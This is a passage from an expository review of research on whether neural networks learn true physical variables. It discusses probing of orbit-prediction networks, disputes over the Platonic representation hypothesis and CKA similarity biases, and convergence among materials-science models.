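Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the additional training damaged the representation it was supposed to measure. They repeated the force task and compared several methods on 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar parameters:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
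| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Additional training of the last layer | 0.65 |
| Additional training of the whole network | 0.05 |

The additional training used only stars of the same mass. Afterwards, the network's coordinates tracked speed and distance less closely. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded the physics and that training on such narrow data overwrote it.

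This is a strong objection to treating poor force predictions as evidence that the network contained no information about force, but a weaker one to the inductive-bias test, which measures how the network generalises when it learns something new. If a little training displaces force, the network has no strong tendency to generalise by it. The table also has no results for an untrained network. Force is a nonlinear function of position, so a linear probe on raw positions was likely to do badly, and a probe on random layers might have done somewhat better.

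In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that doesn't represent positions accurately can't compute distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on them.

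The orbit test also favours Newtonian variables, because the answers in its small datasets were linear functions of the Newtonian state. A network that described each orbit as an ellipse, even just as precisely, would have had to use the 100 examples to learn the conversion. The Othello test avoids this problem because it checks only whether two boards are the same.

### Sound networks with other variables

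Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. They then probed for force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The tasks explain the difference. A network with only two positions can continue the straight line through them, but it then has to correct for acceleration, which is force divided by mass:

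next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, a planet on a circular orbit might have an x-coordinate of 0.98 and then 1.00. If it kept moving in a straight line, it would next be at 1.02. With an acceleration of −1 and a time step of 0.2, the correction is −0.04, which gives the correct value, 0.98. A network given 100 positions can instead fit the whole ellipse, which makes it less sensitive to noise. The networks given longer histories predicted more accurately.

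A researcher who probed only for force would therefore have given the best predictor the lower score. A low score for a known quantity doesn't show that a network has failed to understand the domain, and assuming that it does is the converse of the error in the original argument.

Liu and colleagues still regard the ellipse networks as curve-fitters. They argue that true understanding requires the mechanism, and they speculate that only a network that has it will handle situations unlike its training data. For a single planet around a star of fixed mass, one can calculate the force from the ellipse and the planet's position on it, so neither description is richer. Force is more useful when the situation changes. If there were a second star, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but the force would only gain another term. Researchers would have to test both kinds of network on such a case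 before they could say which understands more.

The double pendulum, in which one swinging arm hangs from another, is a well-known case of networks learning unfamiliar variables. Textbooks describe its state with two angles and the speeds at which they change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, trained networks to extract variables from videos of moving systems. The variables the networks extracted for the double pendulum did not simply match the textbook ones.

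Such a mismatch can be harmless. Suppose a network stores the sine and cosine of a pendulum arm's angle instead of the angle itself. Together they determine the angle exactly, but the angle jumps from 180° to −180° at one point of the circle, while the sine and cosine change smoothly. If all angles are equally common, the best linear probe for the angle has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network represents the angle only roughly. A fairer test would be whether the stored variables determine how the pendulum moves next, which doesn't require them to match any particular list.

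Unfamiliar organisation can also be a defect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture but are organised very differently inside. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. These are fractured because the network handles one piece of information in several separate places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. For example, one network might draw both eyes of a face using a single variable for eye size, while another might draw each eye separately and also change the mouth whenever the left eye grows.

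Both networks could draw the original face perfectly, and a probe might recover eye size from either, but they would differ as soon as someone changed the eye size. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under intervention. It is less clear how common the problem is. Training a network to draw one picture does little to encourage it to reuse a variable, while training it on thousands of faces does much more.

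### When networks agree with each other

If networks with different designs and training data develop similar representations, the similarity may come from the domain itself. This argument could apply even to representations that match no known quantity. The natural abstractions hypothesis is one version of it, and holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. Mini (2022), in the blog post *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, suggests that AlphaZero supports the hypothesis because it developed recognisable chess concepts without human data. Mini also concedes that this isn't very surprising, since chess is something of a toy example. The rules make material and king safety useful to any player, and the researchers who studied AlphaZero searched mainly for concepts that people already had.

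*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear what exactly the networks are supposed to converge to.

The measurements are disputed too. A common measure of global similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks arrange all pairs of inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated networks don't necessarily score 0. If two unrelated embeddings each have d independent coordinates of equal variance, and the comparison uses n inputs, their expected score is roughly

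CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two networks that have nothing in common get a similarity score of 0.2 if their embeddings have 250 coordinates and 0.5 if they have 1,000, so wider networks look more alike. The effect is smaller in real embeddings because their coordinates are correlated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

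Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling which inputs are paired and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Networks for images and text still agreed to some extent on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. It reports agreement on the larger structure too, though this agreement weakens as the comparison requires distances to match more closely.

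Shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but it can't show whether the rest comes from the domain, the training data or the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights, which is one reason to suspect the architecture. Trained models' representations were also more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong than on those that most got right (0.897 versus 0.830), although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. These are raw CKA scores, so their exact sizes mean little, but models evidently can have similar representations without answering correctly.

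### Shared data and shared designs

Materials science offers a better test, because every network should be learning the same physics. In *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, Li and Walsh (2025) compared seven networks that predict atoms' energies and the forces between them. The coordinates in one network's embeddings don't correspond to those in another's, so Li and Walsh chose 100 atoms as anchors and described every other atom by the cosine similarity between its embedding and each anchor's. Each atom then has a list of 100 numbers from each network, in the same order.

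The networks then showed a similar arrangement of the chemical elements, with families such as the halogens grouped together. An untrained copy of one network showed no such pattern. This is evidence that the pattern comes from training, although Li and Walsh judged the pattern from a picture. Kakar, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, quotes Walsh as saying that the work advances the models "toward Plato's 'ideal' reality".

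The detailed scores are less impressive. Three of the networks were versions of one design, MACE, trained on the same dataset, and their global agreement was above 0.86. To compare neighbours, Li and Walsh used the same overlap score that Cavus and colleagues used for lists of neurons, and every pair of networks scored below 0.38. Scores in this range can still reflect substantial overlap, since two lists of ten that share five items score 0.33. But the two Orb networks, whose design doesn't build in the effects of rotation, scored almost zero against the networks whose designs do.

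The networks' embeddings mostly match in which elements they place close together, but match much less in how they represent a rearrangement of the same atoms. Li and Walsh calculated the difference between the embeddings of two crystal forms of titanium dioxide in each network. The differences from the other six networks had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.47 with the difference from the largest MACE network.

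Similar training data could explain much of the agreement that remains. Li and Walsh call the training sets disjoint in their conclusion but refer to overlapping chemical spaces in their abstract. Two datasets can have no entries in common and still cover the same elements, using the same general kind of quantum-mechanical calculation. The networks could then agree on an error in those calculations as easily as on a fact about matter. The same caution applies to Stepurko and Laulainen's crystal study, where largely the same properties were easy to read from both networks.

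Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, which makes it possible to partly separate the effects of training data and architecture. When they arranged the models in a tree by similarity, training data affected a model's position more than architecture did. Two MACE networks with very similar designs ended up far apart because one was trained on small molecules and the other on materials. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) likewise reports that networks still strongly reflect their original training after further training on other data.

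Shared data is not the whole explanation, however. Edamadaka and colleagues found some agreement between networks that take molecules as strings of text and networks that take the atoms' positions in space. A shared architecture or input format can't easily explain this, though both inputs contain information about which atoms are bonded to which.

They also found that networks became more similar to the best one as their energy predictions improved, and they interpret this as convergence on a common representation of physical reality. Part of this trend has a simpler explanation. Networks that predict energies accurately must predict similar energies, and the researchers took the embeddings from the last hidden layer, where that information has to be available.

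In one study, networks trained on materials received molecules unlike anything in their training data. Their energy predictions became worse, but the networks' representations became more alike by global measures. Nearly all of the representations collapsed onto a similar arrangement that contained little information about the molecules.
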